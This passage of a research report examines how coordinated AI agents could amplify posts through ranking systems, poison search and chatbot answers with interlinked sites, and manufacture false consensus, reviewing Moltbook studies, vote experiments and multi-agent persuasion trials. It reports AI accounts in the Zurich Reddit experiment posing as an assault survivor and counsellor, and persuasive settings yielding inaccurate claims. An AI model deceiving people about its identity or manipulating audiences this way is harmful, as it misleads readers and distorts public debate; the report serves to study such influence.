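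A hundred thousand agents published nearly identical lines, probably mostly because the protocol requires that format rather than because they coordinated. Each agent could mint without the others, and where a token has a maximum supply, they compete, since every claim leaves less for the rest. Coordination is more likely where one owner runs many of the accounts, as was probably the case with the identical CLAW instructions that appeared under 136 names. But those posts had an average score of only 1.3, and they were meant to collect tokens, not to persuade anyone to buy them.

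### More comments but lower scores

Promotion would be easier to find in posts that discuss tokens. Zhang and colleagues found that posts containing crypto-related keywords averaged 34.3 points, 64% lower than the 96.3 for all other posts, but drew 35% more comments. They thought this pattern was more consistent with bots inflating the discussion than with real approval.

The comparison has two serious problems. One of the keywords was "MOLT", which is part of the platform's name and appears in 44,094 of the 76,359 posts that the researchers counted as crypto-related. The gap in scores also depends heavily on the four posts about machine liberation whose scores almost certainly came from rigged voting. Together they had about 2.77 million points, roughly a third of all points on the site. If all four were in the non-crypto group, removing them would lower that group's average to about 51,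 and crypto posts would score only a third lower than that.

Comments were also a poor sign of interest throughout Moltbook. About 51% were exact copies of other comments, and one comment appeared 10,637 times. Automated accounts that reply to whatever they find could therefore raise a post's comment count without trying to promote a token. Readers who think a token is a scam could also raise the count, since they may comment on the post but not vote for it.

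Low scores count somewhat against organised promotion, because an operator trying to make a token look popular would want votes as well as comments, and Moltbook's voting system was easy to exploit. The pattern is a reason to look for promoters, but it doesn't identify any. Better evidence would be a group of accounts that repeatedly commented on posts about the same token within minutes of each other, especially if payment records linked their wallets.

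### Agents that hire and pay

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, classified about 106,000 English-language Moltbook posts and placed 18% of them under economic activity. Some posts describe marketplaces where agents hire each other for tasks from data scraping to social engineering (manipulating people into giving access or information), with prices in tokens such as CLAW or SHELL. One agent asked for votes and proposed to spend a token's fees on finding its owner a girlfriend. Another wrote that it wanted to be the first to pay its own server bills.

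A post offering work shows what an agent, or the person behind it, wrote, but not whether anyone accepted the offer, did the work or was paid. Li and colleagues interpret such posts as agents seeking financial independence, although the idea may have come from the agents' owners. To establish that agents were hiring one another, a researcher would have to match offers to completed work and to transfers between wallets with different owners.

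The agents in Andon Labs' vending machine simulations could manage a budget over many steps and make deals with one another. But their money was simulated, and they were trying to earn profits from customers, not to change anyone's opinions.

An agent with a funded wallet can easily send money to anyone who has a wallet address, and it could offer a reward for a post, a video or attendance at a rally. In the Truth Terminal case, however, the documented payments went from people to the agent. The Moltbook studies don't record agents paying people for such work either.

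Tokens could also help finance political messages. GNET, a research network that studies extremism and technology, describes an antisemitic meme token called GOYIM whose website shows posts from X next to live price data. Visitors can go directly from the propaganda to trading the token, and anyone who buys it has a financial reason to spread the message. Agents could hold such a token and promote it around the clock, but GNET describes human users and gives no evidence that agents have done this.

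None of these cases shows agents pooling money they control to sway an audience. Truth Terminal was a single agent, and a person held its wallet. Moltbook's agents collected tokens under separate names, and Ayan's figures cover how many posts claimed tokens but not what anyone later bought with them. To show that agents had financed a campaign together, an investigator would have to trace money from several of their wallets to advertisers or promoters. Public blockchains make such payments easier to follow than bank transfers, but a payment record, like a post, doesn't show whether the agent or its owner made the decision.

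## How coordinated accounts change what people see

Agents can gain an audience without paying for advertising through a platform's ranking system, the software that orders posts in a feed. Most ranking systems treat likes, replies and shares as evidence that a post will interest other people, and a group of accounts can supply all three within minutes. Amplification means raising a post's visibility this way, as distinct from writing it.

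### From a small push to a real audience

The process has four steps:

1. Someone publishes a post, and the platform shows it to a few people.
2. Coordinated accounts immediately like it, share it or comment on it.
3. The ranking system treats this activity as interest and shows the post to more people.
4. Some of those people respond, and their genuine responses raise the post further.

After the fourth step, the coordinated accounts can stop, and whether the post keeps rising depends on real users. As with the price of GOAT, the loop fades unless each round of viewers responds strongly enough to bring in the next.

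Platforms differ in what they reward. NYU CSMaP, a research centre on social media and politics, quotes one interpretation of the ranking weights that Twitter released in 2023. By that interpretation, a like counted half as much as a retweet, a reply as much as 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author answered as much as 75 retweets. Twitter applied the weights to the predicted probability that a viewer would take each action, so fake replies helped a post only if they raised that prediction.

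X (formerly Twitter) has since moved to a single model based on Grok, according to xAI's notes on the code (2026). Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* explains that the model learned in training that posts with many likes, replies and reposts may interest other people. A commentator at helloai, in *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*, found no explicit term in the code for how quickly a post gains engagement in its first minutes, but the model could still have learned such a pattern from its training data. Researchers quoted in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) doubt that the published code helps anyone understand how X works. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how much ten early likes help a post, as they once could on Reddit.

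### What ten votes were worth on Reddit

Reddit formerly published the formula for its "hot" ranking, which Miller (2015), in *Deriving the Reddit Formula*, sets out and analyses. For a post with more upvotes (U) than downvotes (D), it is

score = log₁₀(U − D) + t / 45,000

where t is the number of seconds from a fixed moment in December 2005 to the post's publication. Posts with higher scores come first. An old post never loses points, but each new post starts with more than the last. Since 45,000 seconds is 12.5 hours, a post needs ten times the net votes to rank level with one published 12.5 hours later.

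Suppose ten agents upvote a post. The table shows how much age their votes offset, depending on how many net votes the post already has.

| Net votes before | Net votes after | Age offset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 13 hours |
| 10 | 20 | 3.8 hours |
| 100 | 110 | 31 minutes |
| 1,000 | 1,010 | 3 minutes |

The formula does not account for when a vote arrives. Early votes matter more because the total is still small, and because a post that ranks well while it is new has more time to collect genuine votes.

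When a post has more downvotes than upvotes, the formula subtracts the logarithm instead of adding it. Ten downvotes on a post with one net vote leave it at −9 and set it back by about 12 hours, so a group can bury a rival's post as easily as it can promote its own.

Miller shows that the formula suits someone who visits about every 5.4 hours, if the aim is to show them posts they will like and haven't seen. A 13-hour advantage therefore lasts for more than two such visits. He also criticises the formula for using only the difference between upvotes and downvotes. A post with 1,000 upvotes and 900 downvotes ranks the same as one with 100 upvotes and no downvotes, so enough fake upvotes can cancel out widespread dislike.

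### Do people follow the first votes?

Besides moving a post, votes can influence how later viewers rate it. In an experiment published in 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor randomly altered the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months on a news-discussion site similar to Reddit, according to MIT News. When they gave a comment a favourable rating, the next viewer was 32% more likely to rate it favourably too, and its final rating was 25% higher on average. An unfavourable rating also drew more unfavourable ones, but other users' favourable ratings more than offset them. The herding appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT or general news.

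*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) reports a similar test on Reddit itself. From September 2013 to January 2014, the researchers' software randomly gave an upvote, a downvote or no vote to 93,019 new posts and, separately, to 96,486 comments. The software checked the scores four days later, and the researchers removed their own votes from the scores before comparing them.

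| One random vote | Average final score | Chance of a very high score |
|---|---|---|
| Upvote on a post | +11% | +24.6% |
| Downvote on a post | −5% | Little change |
| Upvote on a comment | No significant gain | Little change |
| Downvote on a comment | −37% | −46.6% |

For posts, a very high score means at least 2,000. Most posts never scored above 2, so the upvote mainly helped posts that were already capable of becoming popular.

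Delaying the vote by up to an hour made little difference to posts. Early votes could still matter, since an hour is short compared with the formula's 12.5 hours and a typical post would still have had very few votes by then. For comments, the effect of an upvote faded with delay and was no longer significant after an hour.

The two experiments got different results for downvotes, probably because the sites displayed comments differently. The site in Muchnik's experiment sorted comments by date, so readers still saw a comment with a bad rating and could correct the rating. Glenski and Weninger point out that on Reddit, one downvote in a long thread may be enough to push a comment out of the default view, so few people will see it and correct its rating.

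Sorting by date also means that the herding on Muchnik's site must have come from the rating itself rather than from a better position on the page. On Reddit, position probably mattered more. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 American Reddit users screenshots of ten trending posts and asked which they would like to read. Moving a post from the top to somewhere between sixth and tenth place made the odds of a participant choosing it about 40% lower, although few participants named position as a reason. Showing or hiding vote and comment counts made no significant difference.

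Counts may matter more when they are close to zero. In an experiment covering 5.5 million ad impressions on the Chinese platform WeChat, ads with one visible like drew nearly one percentage point more likes and clicks than ads with none, according to HKUST (2025). Chan and colleagues used posts that had already reached a list of popular posts, so participants could learn little from the counts. Position also didn't change how relevant, trustworthy or well made participants thought a post was, so amplification can change what people read without changing what they think of it.

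Other kinds of encouragement may not work. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026), apparent humans and bots gave symbolic awards to Reddit users. The awards didn't make recipients more active or increase their impact, and awards from bots that said they had picked the recipient by lottery could reduce both. Awards may have had less effect than votes because an award is mainly a message to one user, while votes affect the ranking everyone sees.

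### Comments that make a post look contested

Agents can also write the discussion under a post, as the "Mother-Child" commenting network did. The best evidence on how people respond to such comments comes from a Facebook experiment with text from real users. Donati and Song (2026), in *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, worked with Color of Change, an American racial justice organisation:

1. They advertised posts to about 135,000 people and collected the comments.
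2. They advertised some of the same posts to about a million other people, with no comments, two supportive comments, two opposing comments, or one of each.
3. They hid new comments, so that later viewers saw only the chosen ones.
4. They showed each ad to a person at most once and told Facebook to maximise reach, not engagement, so that its software had less reason to favour the version with the best response.

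Any pair of comments made people more likely to expand the post, from about 0.25% of viewers to 0.30%. Only opposing comments clearly increased further engagement, raising reactions, comments and shares by about 43% and link clicks by 15%, from roughly 0.23% of viewers to 0.26%. The increase came mainly from conservative areas, where the posts had drawn the least engagement.

Hostile commenters can therefore bring more attention to the post they attack. The effect could be larger on an ordinary feed, where the extra reactions might lead the ranking system to show the post to more people. In a separate survey experiment, however, similar opposing comments cut donations to the organisation by 7.2%, so an operator who counts only clicks could mistake a loss of support for a success.

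### MoltGraph's measurements on Moltbook

The vote experiments tested one vote at a time. *MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) studied what happened when many agents acted on the same post. Its dataset covers Moltbook from 28 January to 26 February 2026, with 11,874 agents, 57,465 posts and 101,500 comments. It also includes 31 snapshots of the site's feeds, taken about ten and a half hours apart, which give a rough measure of exposure.

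A coordination episode is, by default, at least five different agents acting on the same post or comment within a ten-minute window, soon after its publication. For example, five agents commenting on a new post between 12:00 and 12:09 would count. Overlapping windows count as one episode.

They found 5,479 episodes on posts and 13 on comments. An episode on a post involved 8.8 agents on average, and 98.33% of these episodes lasted less than 24 hours. The study also gives an average length of four minutes, which can't be the mean, because the 1.67% of episodes that lasted a day or more would alone raise the mean to at least 24 minutes. Short episodes are to be expected anyway, because the study's definition is based on ten-minute bursts.

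Mukherjee and colleagues then compared posts that had an episode with posts that had none, from the same community and a similar time. They calculated the difference, or lift, as

lift = 100 × (average for coordinated posts − average for matched posts) / average for matched posts

Early interaction, measured over five days, was 506% higher for coordinated posts, or about six times as high. Exposure in the snapshots was 243% higher, or about 3.4 times as high. Both figures use the default definition, which gave the largest increases of the six definitions the researchers tried.

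| Definition of an episode | Early interaction | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 3 agents in 5 minutes | +487% | +185% |
| 3 agents in 10 minutes | +436% | +166% |
| 5 agents in 5 minutes | +413% | +126% |
| 5 agents in 10 minutes (default) | +506% | +243% |
| 7 agents in 5 minutes | +402% | +112% |
| 7 agents in 10 minutes | +352% | +102% |
| Default, without system-linked accounts | +365% | +105% |

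The last row leaves out accounts linked to running the site. Moltbook's creator had 2,328 agents tied to his X account, many of them for maintenance and testing. Leaving out the site-linked accounts reduced the number of coordinated posts in the comparison from 5,479 to 2,375.

Part of the lift in early interaction comes from how coordinated posts are defined. A post counts as coordinated only if at least five agents acted on it early, while the average post in the dataset had 1.8 comments. If the matched posts averaged 1.8 interactions, a post with 8.8 agents acting once each would show a lift of nearly 400% even if nobody else responded. This calculation is rough because the matched posts may have had a different average, but it suggests that the coordinated actions themselves could account for most of the 506% lift.

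The exposure figure doesn't have this flaw, but a post's prominence may cause the burst of comments, rather than the other way around. Waking agents read the top of the feed first, so five of them may comment on a post there within ten minutes without coordinating. The researchers' labels can't settle this. They used Moltbook's own spam flags to pick out suspicious activity, nobody checked the results by hand, and the researchers themselves call the labels weak.

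The snapshots are also sparse. They record 3,100 appearances in total, so they can't have captured more than 3,100 different posts. Yet the study reports that 87% of coordinated posts appeared at least once, which would be about 4,780 of the 5,479. Beside that percentage it gives a count of about 80, which would be 87% of only 92 posts. The exposure estimate may therefore be based on far fewer than 5,479 posts.

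A stronger analysis would count only responses from agents outside the episode, made after the episode ended. Randomly assigning votes, as was done on Reddit, would be even better. Even then, the audience would be other agents, who may be instructed to read and answer whatever is at the top of the feed. People could read Moltbook too, but the dataset doesn't record what they saw.

### Trending lists, linked websites and chatbots

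A trending list shows topics whose popularity is rising quickly, so a burst of posts about an obscure hashtag can count for more than steady discussion of a familiar one. Trending topics also reach people who don't use the platform. Glenski and Weninger note that news programmes have segments on what is trending and that live presidential debates have used questions popular on social media.

Agents can also coordinate through ordinary websites. Search engines treat links from other sites as a sign that a page is worth showing. An operator can have agents build a dozen local news sites that link to and cite one another. A reader who checks a claim from one site then finds it on several others, all set up by the same operator.

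Such sites can influence people who never visit them, because chatbots may repeat what they contain. Suppose that the operator wants to stop a bus lane and that little independent reporting on it exists:

1. The sites publish articles about an invented study, according to which a similar lane halved local shops' takings.
2. A resident asks a chatbot how bus lanes affect shops.
3. The chatbot runs a web search, which returns several of these articles.
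4. It summarises them, perhaps with three citations that look independent.

The resident sees a tidy answer but not the unfamiliar websites behind it. Planted text can also enter the data that developers use to train later models, and a chatbot trained on it may repeat the claim without searching or giving a source. The approach should work best on narrow questions with few good sources, since chatbots have plenty of other material on well-covered topics. Developers can counter it by screening sources and treating pages with a common origin as one source. None of the experiments on votes and comments measures this influence through chatbots.

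### What platforms remove and what they ignore

Operators can buy likes instead of using agents to produce them, and the market for likes is long-standing. *Study Finds ‘Collusion Network’ of Fake Likes on Facebook* (Shen, 2017) describes one source that researchers uncovered. For *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) tested this market on behalf of a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga. Between September and November 2025, they bought likes, comments, views, shares and followers for 126 non-political posts on seven platforms. On X, €10 could buy about 156,000 views.

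| Platform | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Fake engagement still online after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% |
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |

The study gives two different figures for TikTok. VKontakte, a Russian network, removed almost all the accounts but left most of their engagement in place.

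On average, the platforms removed about half of the accounts, up from 13% in 2024. But sellers still delivered about 76% of the orders within three days, down from about 96% in 2024. If a post needs likes in its first few hours to be widely seen, removing them four weeks later doesn't undo their effect. Slower delivery may therefore protect a feed more than later removal does.

Advertising lets accounts reach people without relying on organic ranking. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues bought ready-made advertising accounts and spent €130 on ads, which received 206,234 views. They also ordered fake comments for the ads. Instagram posts received more than three times as many comments as ordered, while Facebook posts received almost none and TikTok posts received none.

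These tests measured what disappeared from view, but a platform can also leave a fake vote visible and ignore it in the ranking. *Inside the news.yc ranking formula* (2009) describes code for the discussion site Hacker News that ignores upvotes from suspected sockpuppets (extra accounts that one person runs under other names). To fight spam, Reddit altered the upvote and downvote totals it displayed, which made it harder for the owner of fake accounts to tell which votes counted. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* reports that in August 2026 X published more of its ranking and filtering code, along with a tool that shows users whether its ranking systems have affected their posts.

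Measuring how well platforms discount fake votes is much harder than counting how many they remove. A researcher would have to publish matched posts, buy engagement for a random half of them, and compare how many real people saw each half. An old experiment by Glenski and Weninger gives some indication. Their software cast about 129,000 random votes on Reddit in five months, and their periodic checks found no sign that the site had blocked the accounts or ignored the votes. They thought this was because they had spread the votes widely instead of favouring one author, community or type of content. A campaign has to favour something, but a hundred agents that also vote on unrelated posts would look more like ordinary users than a botnet promoting a single cause would.

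## Whether many artificial voices persuade better than one

A ranking system can show people a post, but they may still disagree with it. A hundred agents could change more minds than one for two reasons. They can supply more or better arguments, which a single agent could also do if people read enough of its posts. They can also create a synthetic consensus, the false impression that many independent people agree. An experiment that measures this second effect has to keep the arguments the same and change only the number of voices.

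### Why agreement persuades

People move towards a group's view partly because they treat other people's opinions as evidence. A resident who knows nothing about bus lanes may reasonably assume that ten shopkeepers who oppose one have noticed a problem with it. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024) calls this informational influence and distinguishes it from normative influence, the wish to meet others' expectations. Under normative influence, the resident may side with the shopkeepers just to avoid being the odd one out.

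In a classic experiment, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked participants to make an easy visual judgement after everyone else had given the same wrong answer. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reports that participants went along with the group in 37% of trials on average. The right answer was obvious, so the wish to fit in probably explains much of this conformity.

Repetition can persuade people without any group pressure. People find a familiar statement easier to take in, and they tend to mistake that ease for a sign of truth. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. Because agents vary their wording, they can repeat a claim many times without looking like spam.

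People also judge what is normal by what they see others say. If most comments in a local forum attack the bus lane, a supporter may stop posting because she thinks her neighbours oppose it. Her silence then makes the forum look even more hostile. Her opinion hasn't changed, so a study that measures only opinions would miss this effect.

Exposing the one operator behind all the accounts would not undo all of their influence. Readers who learn this should stop treating the accounts' agreement as evidence, but the claim may still feel familiar.

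### When ten voices count as ten

Bayes' rule shows how much agreement is worth as evidence. The odds that a claim is true, after hearing a statement, are the earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(statement | claim true) / P(statement | claim false)

Suppose a resident thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that the bus lane delays ambulances. Each neighbour has an 80% chance of saying it does if that is true, and a 40% chance if it is false. Each independent neighbour who says so therefore doubles the odds, and ten of them multiply it by 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

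| What the resident hears | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| One neighbour | 2 | 18% |
| Ten independent neighbours | 1,024 | 99% |
| Ten accounts repeating one neighbour | 2 | 18% |
| Ten accounts whose operator would make the claim either way | 1 | 10% |

When nine comments repeat one neighbour's claim, they add no evidence, because they would follow the first comment whether or not the claim was true. An operator who would post the claim even if it were false provides no evidence for it.

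Usually the resident can't be sure which case applies. Let q be the probability that one such operator runs all ten accounts. If the neighbours are otherwise independent, the likelihood ratio is

[q + (1 − q) × 0.8¹⁰] / [q + (1 − q) × 0.4¹⁰]

If q is only 5%, the ratio drops from 1,024 to about 3, and the chance that the claim is true drops from 99% to 25%. A small suspicion matters this much because ten real neighbours would all make the claim only about 11% of the time even if it were true, whereas the operator's accounts would always make it.

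Voices can also share a source when no single operator controls them, as copies of one model do. Song and colleagues point out that anyone can easily set up several agents on the same data, so the number of agents that hold an opinion is no evidence of its accuracy.

### How persuasive a single agent is

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is the largest study of persuasion by chatbots. Its 76,977 British participants each discussed political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. They rated their agreement with the model's position on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation averaging nine minutes. In the average condition, opinions moved 9.4 points further toward the model's position than in a control group. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message,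 so an agent that answers objections has an advantage over an account that only posts.

The researchers compared several ways to make a model more persuasive:

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Choosing each reply with a model trained to predict persuasion (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
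| Tailoring the conversation to the person | 0.4 |

Choosing replies this way raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 to 9 points, matching one version of GPT-4o, so an operator doesn't need the largest model.

The more persuasive settings also tended to be less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of settings would move opinions by 15.9 points, with about 30% of claims inaccurate. But false claims did not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive.

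The voter studies by Lin and colleagues in *Nature* found smaller effects. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that more than 2,300 Americans talked to a model that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The conversations raised support for the model's candidate by about 2–3 points on a 100-point scale. In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the shift reached double digits. Across countries and models, claims for right-leaning candidates were less accurate than those for left-leaning ones.

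Vargiu and Nai contrast these results with political advertising, which they estimate shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The two measures differ, though. Someone who moves from 20 to 23 on a scale of support for a candidate will probably still vote for the opponent.

Conversation and tailoring don't always make AI more persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found shifts of about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, but no evidence that interactive or targeted messages did better than one generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues, with a far larger sample, also found little benefit from tailoring. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary online workers, the best performers in a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions. A single agent can already be more persuasive than most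 people, so an experiment on groups of agents has to show what the others add.

### Experiments with several agents

Song and colleagues ran an early test of whether several agents persuade better than one. Other researchers followed with different tasks: Tsuchiya and Baba; Lee and Lee, in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026); and Chen, Liu and colleagues, in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026).

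| Experiment | People | Agents | Task | How the agents appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | 93 | 1, 3 or 5 | Discuss self-driving cars and violent video games | Labelled as AI |
| Tsuchiya and Baba | 348 | 1, 3 or 5 | Predict incomes, reoffending or dating choices | Labelled as AI |
| Lee and Lee | 127 | 3 | Discuss questions of fact and of value | As agents in a group chat |
| Chen and colleagues | 127 | 0 to 18 in a group of 24 | Agree on how to describe a shape | As anonymous partners, not disclosed as AI |

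Song and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of the number of voices. Their participants heard the same arguments in the same order, from either one agent or three or five agents taking turns. When the agents disagreed with them, participants who faced three agents moved 0.51 points towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while those who faced one moved 0.16 points away. Five agents had no significant advantage over one. The researchers suggest that participants felt five agents in full agreement threatened their freedom to decide, so some pushed back.

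Participants felt more pressure to agree when they faced more agents, but they didn't report relying more on what the agents knew. One participant said the agents seemed like "a high school clique that I wasn't a part of". Some of the pressure may have come from a separate host agent, which pointed out that the others all agreed. Participants in the five-agent group were also about seven years younger on average than those in the other two groups, and younger people in that group tended to report more pressure.

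These results are only suggestive because each group had about 30 people. When the researchers analysed the two topics separately, three agents did significantly better than a single agent on only one topic.

**Tsuchiya and Baba** found that agreement among AI advisers mattered more than their number. Each participant made 50 predictions and could revise each one after seeing the advice. The advisers were simple prediction programs, each right 70% of the time, with explanations written by GPT-4o. Going from one adviser to three or five did not consistently make people rely on the advice more. But people who had first disagreed with a panel of three were much more likely to switch if the panel was unanimous:

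| Task | Switched to a unanimous panel's answer | Switched to a split panel's majority answer |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% |

Participants also gave up correct answers. In the income task, those who were right kept their answer only 21% of the time when the panel was unanimously wrong, compared with 60% when the panel was split.

Some of this switching was sensible, because unanimous advice was more likely to be right. But all the programs had learned from samples of the same 500 cases, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement among independent advisers. The researchers didn't assign agreement at random, so the cases where the programs made the same prediction may have differed from the rest in other ways.

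Lee and Lee had participants chat with three GPT-4o agents over four rounds and varied how many of the agents opposed them. For some participants, all three agents were opponents throughout. Others had one opponent and two supporters, and a third group started that way before the two supporters switched sides one after the other. On questions of fact, participants changed their opinions fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed them throughout. On questions of value, the differences between the groups were smaller and less consistent.

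This suggests that participants treated agreement as evidence, which Song and colleagues' participants did not report doing. Both findings may be right, since people don't always know what influenced them. However, Lee and Lee had no single-agent group, and three opponents can present more arguments than one, so the number of voices may not explain the whole effect.

When agreeing agents sounded repetitive or scripted, some participants suspected coordination and held more firmly to their own view. An operator may be able to avoid this by having one agent start out doubtful and then give in. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), participants changed their attitudes more when they saw a second agent accept the argument than when they saw it hold out. But an agent that holds out may encourage people to resist, which could explain part of the difference.

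Chen and colleagues hid the agents among people. Over 40 rounds, random pairs described the same abstract shape, then saw each other's description and how closely the two matched. Compared with an all-human group, agreement was 8% stronger in a group with three agents, but 23% weaker with eight and 15% weaker with twelve. With eighteen agents, agreement was strong again, but the group adopted the agents' style of description, using words such as "triangle" and "square", whereas the group with three agents had settled on words such as "rabbit" and "sit". The six people in the eighteen-agent group were also less satisfied with the final description than people in the three-agent group.

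The researchers interpret this as three phases, in which a few agents help people agree, a moderate number disrupt agreement, and a large majority takes over. But the 127 participants are exactly enough to fill each of the study's eight conditions once, including three variations on the group with eight agents, so the differences could partly reflect chance in how particular groups developed. The instructions also rewarded matching a partner's wording, so people could adopt the agents' words without changing any belief.

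### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who had not agreed to take part. They used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community of almost four million people who post opinions and invite others to challenge them. An author who finds a reply convincing gives it a "delta". *Can AI Change Your View?*, the researchers' own summary, describes the procedure:

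1. Software selected new posts that a model could answer without knowledge of recent events.
2. It assigned each post at random to one of three kinds of reply. A generic reply used only the post, while a personalised one also used the author's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, as inferred from earlier posts. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas.
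3. The software generated 16 replies, and a language model chose the best in a knockout tournament.
4. A researcher checked the text, and one of the experiment's accounts posted it.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) reports that 18% of personalised replies earned a delta, compared with 17% of generic replies and 9% of replies from the specially trained model. The rate for ordinary users was 3%.

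The comparison with ordinary users is the weakest part of the study, because random assignment covered only the three kinds of AI reply. The 3% figure for ordinary users includes comments from anyone who chose to reply, however hastily, whereas each AI reply was the best of 16 and answered a post chosen for its suitability. The analysis also left out 583 of 1,061 posts because they had since disappeared. If users were more likely to delete their posts after certain kinds of discussion, this could have distorted the results.

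The Decoder reports totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, a rate of 7.7%. This is well above 3% but less than half the rate for personalised replies. The totals may include comments that the analysis left out.

The AI accounts also lied about who they were. One posed as a sexual assault survivor and another as a trauma counsellor, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments after Reddit allowed moderators to release them, and found that 43% claimed a personal identity and 65% appealed to first-hand experience. Invented experience may therefore have persuaded people as much as the arguments did.

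The lack of consent caused most of the public anger. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university stood by its approval of the study but that the lead researcher had received a warning. In 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, Reddit's top lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical", and the university said the results would not be published.

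The experiment used dozens of accounts, but the released comments were spread over 1,515 discussions, so the accounts almost never appeared together. The results are therefore evidence about one covert persuader at a time, not about synthetic consensus.

### Whether a committed minority can tip a group

A small group that never gives way can sometimes change what everyone else does. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. They played a version of the naming game that Flint Ashery and colleagues later gave to language models. Players named a pictured face and won or lost real money. Once everyone in a group used the same name, the researchers added accomplices who always used a different one.

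The five groups with less than 25% accomplices kept their original name, and on average only 6% of the other members were using the new one at the end. In the five groups with 25% to 31% accomplices, most of the other members switched. In one pair of groups, a single extra accomplice was enough to change the outcome.

A minority can get a whole group to adopt a new name because people remember only some of their past partners. Suppose that each person remembers the last 12 and switches once at least seven of them have used the new name. If accomplices make up 15% of partners, about 0.07% of runs of 12 partners will include seven or more accomplices by chance. If they make up 25%, about 1.4% will, which is twenty times as many. Each person who switches then makes the new name more common for everyone else. If people switch to the new name faster than they switch back, the whole group ends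 up using it.

Centola and colleagues stress that 25% is not a universal threshold. Their participants had no attachment to either name and lost money whenever they failed to match. A voter has much less to lose by keeping an unpopular opinion and may care about it deeply. The researchers' model predicted only slightly higher thresholds for people who favoured the established name, but nobody tested that prediction on participants.

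On a social network, the relevant figure is the agents' share of the voices a person encounters. A hundred agents are a negligible part of a platform with millions of users, but they would make up a quarter of a forum with 300 other active members. They could also increase their share of what people see by upvoting one another's posts early. Even if people then started using different words or slogans, this would not show that their beliefs had changed.

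### From paid participants to ordinary readers

Most participants in these experiments were paid to take part and had to read what the agents wrote. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants needed only two exchanges to be paid but averaged seven, so many seem to have been interested. On a social network, though, people can scroll past a political argument or read the other side's reply.

Reading a few comments may have much less effect than a conversation. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), 391 people read three messages about universal basic income, penalty shoot-outs or weight-loss drugs. Their opinions changed little overall.

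Few of the studies checked whether the effects lasted. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the initial change from conversations with GPT-4o remained after a month, and Vargiu and Nai report about a third for the voter studies. Both figures are for single agents. Song and colleagues, Lee and Lee, and Tsuchiya and Baba all measured the effects of several agents within a single session of an hour or less.

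Many participants also knew they were dealing with AI, and in the voter studies they knew it would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). The results could therefore underestimate the influence of covert agents, since Chen and colleagues found that people were less willing to adopt a description if they thought it came from an AI. But suspicion doesn't always remove an agent's influence. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), a bot remained influential even though 51% of participants in its networks reported interacting with a bot, compared with 22% in networks without one.

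For synthetic consensus, the most important case is a group of agents that readers take for separate people. Chen and colleagues concealed that their agents were AI but studied descriptions of a shape, while the Zurich researchers studied opinions but almost always used one account per discussion. *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) describes a test closer to this case, in which people in networks of 25 revise their opinions after reading their neighbours' statements, without knowing which neighbours are AI. To isolate the effect of apparent agreement, researchers would also have to give every participant the same arguments and vary only how many neighbours seemed to agree with them.

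## Influence campaigns run with AI agents in 2025 and 2026

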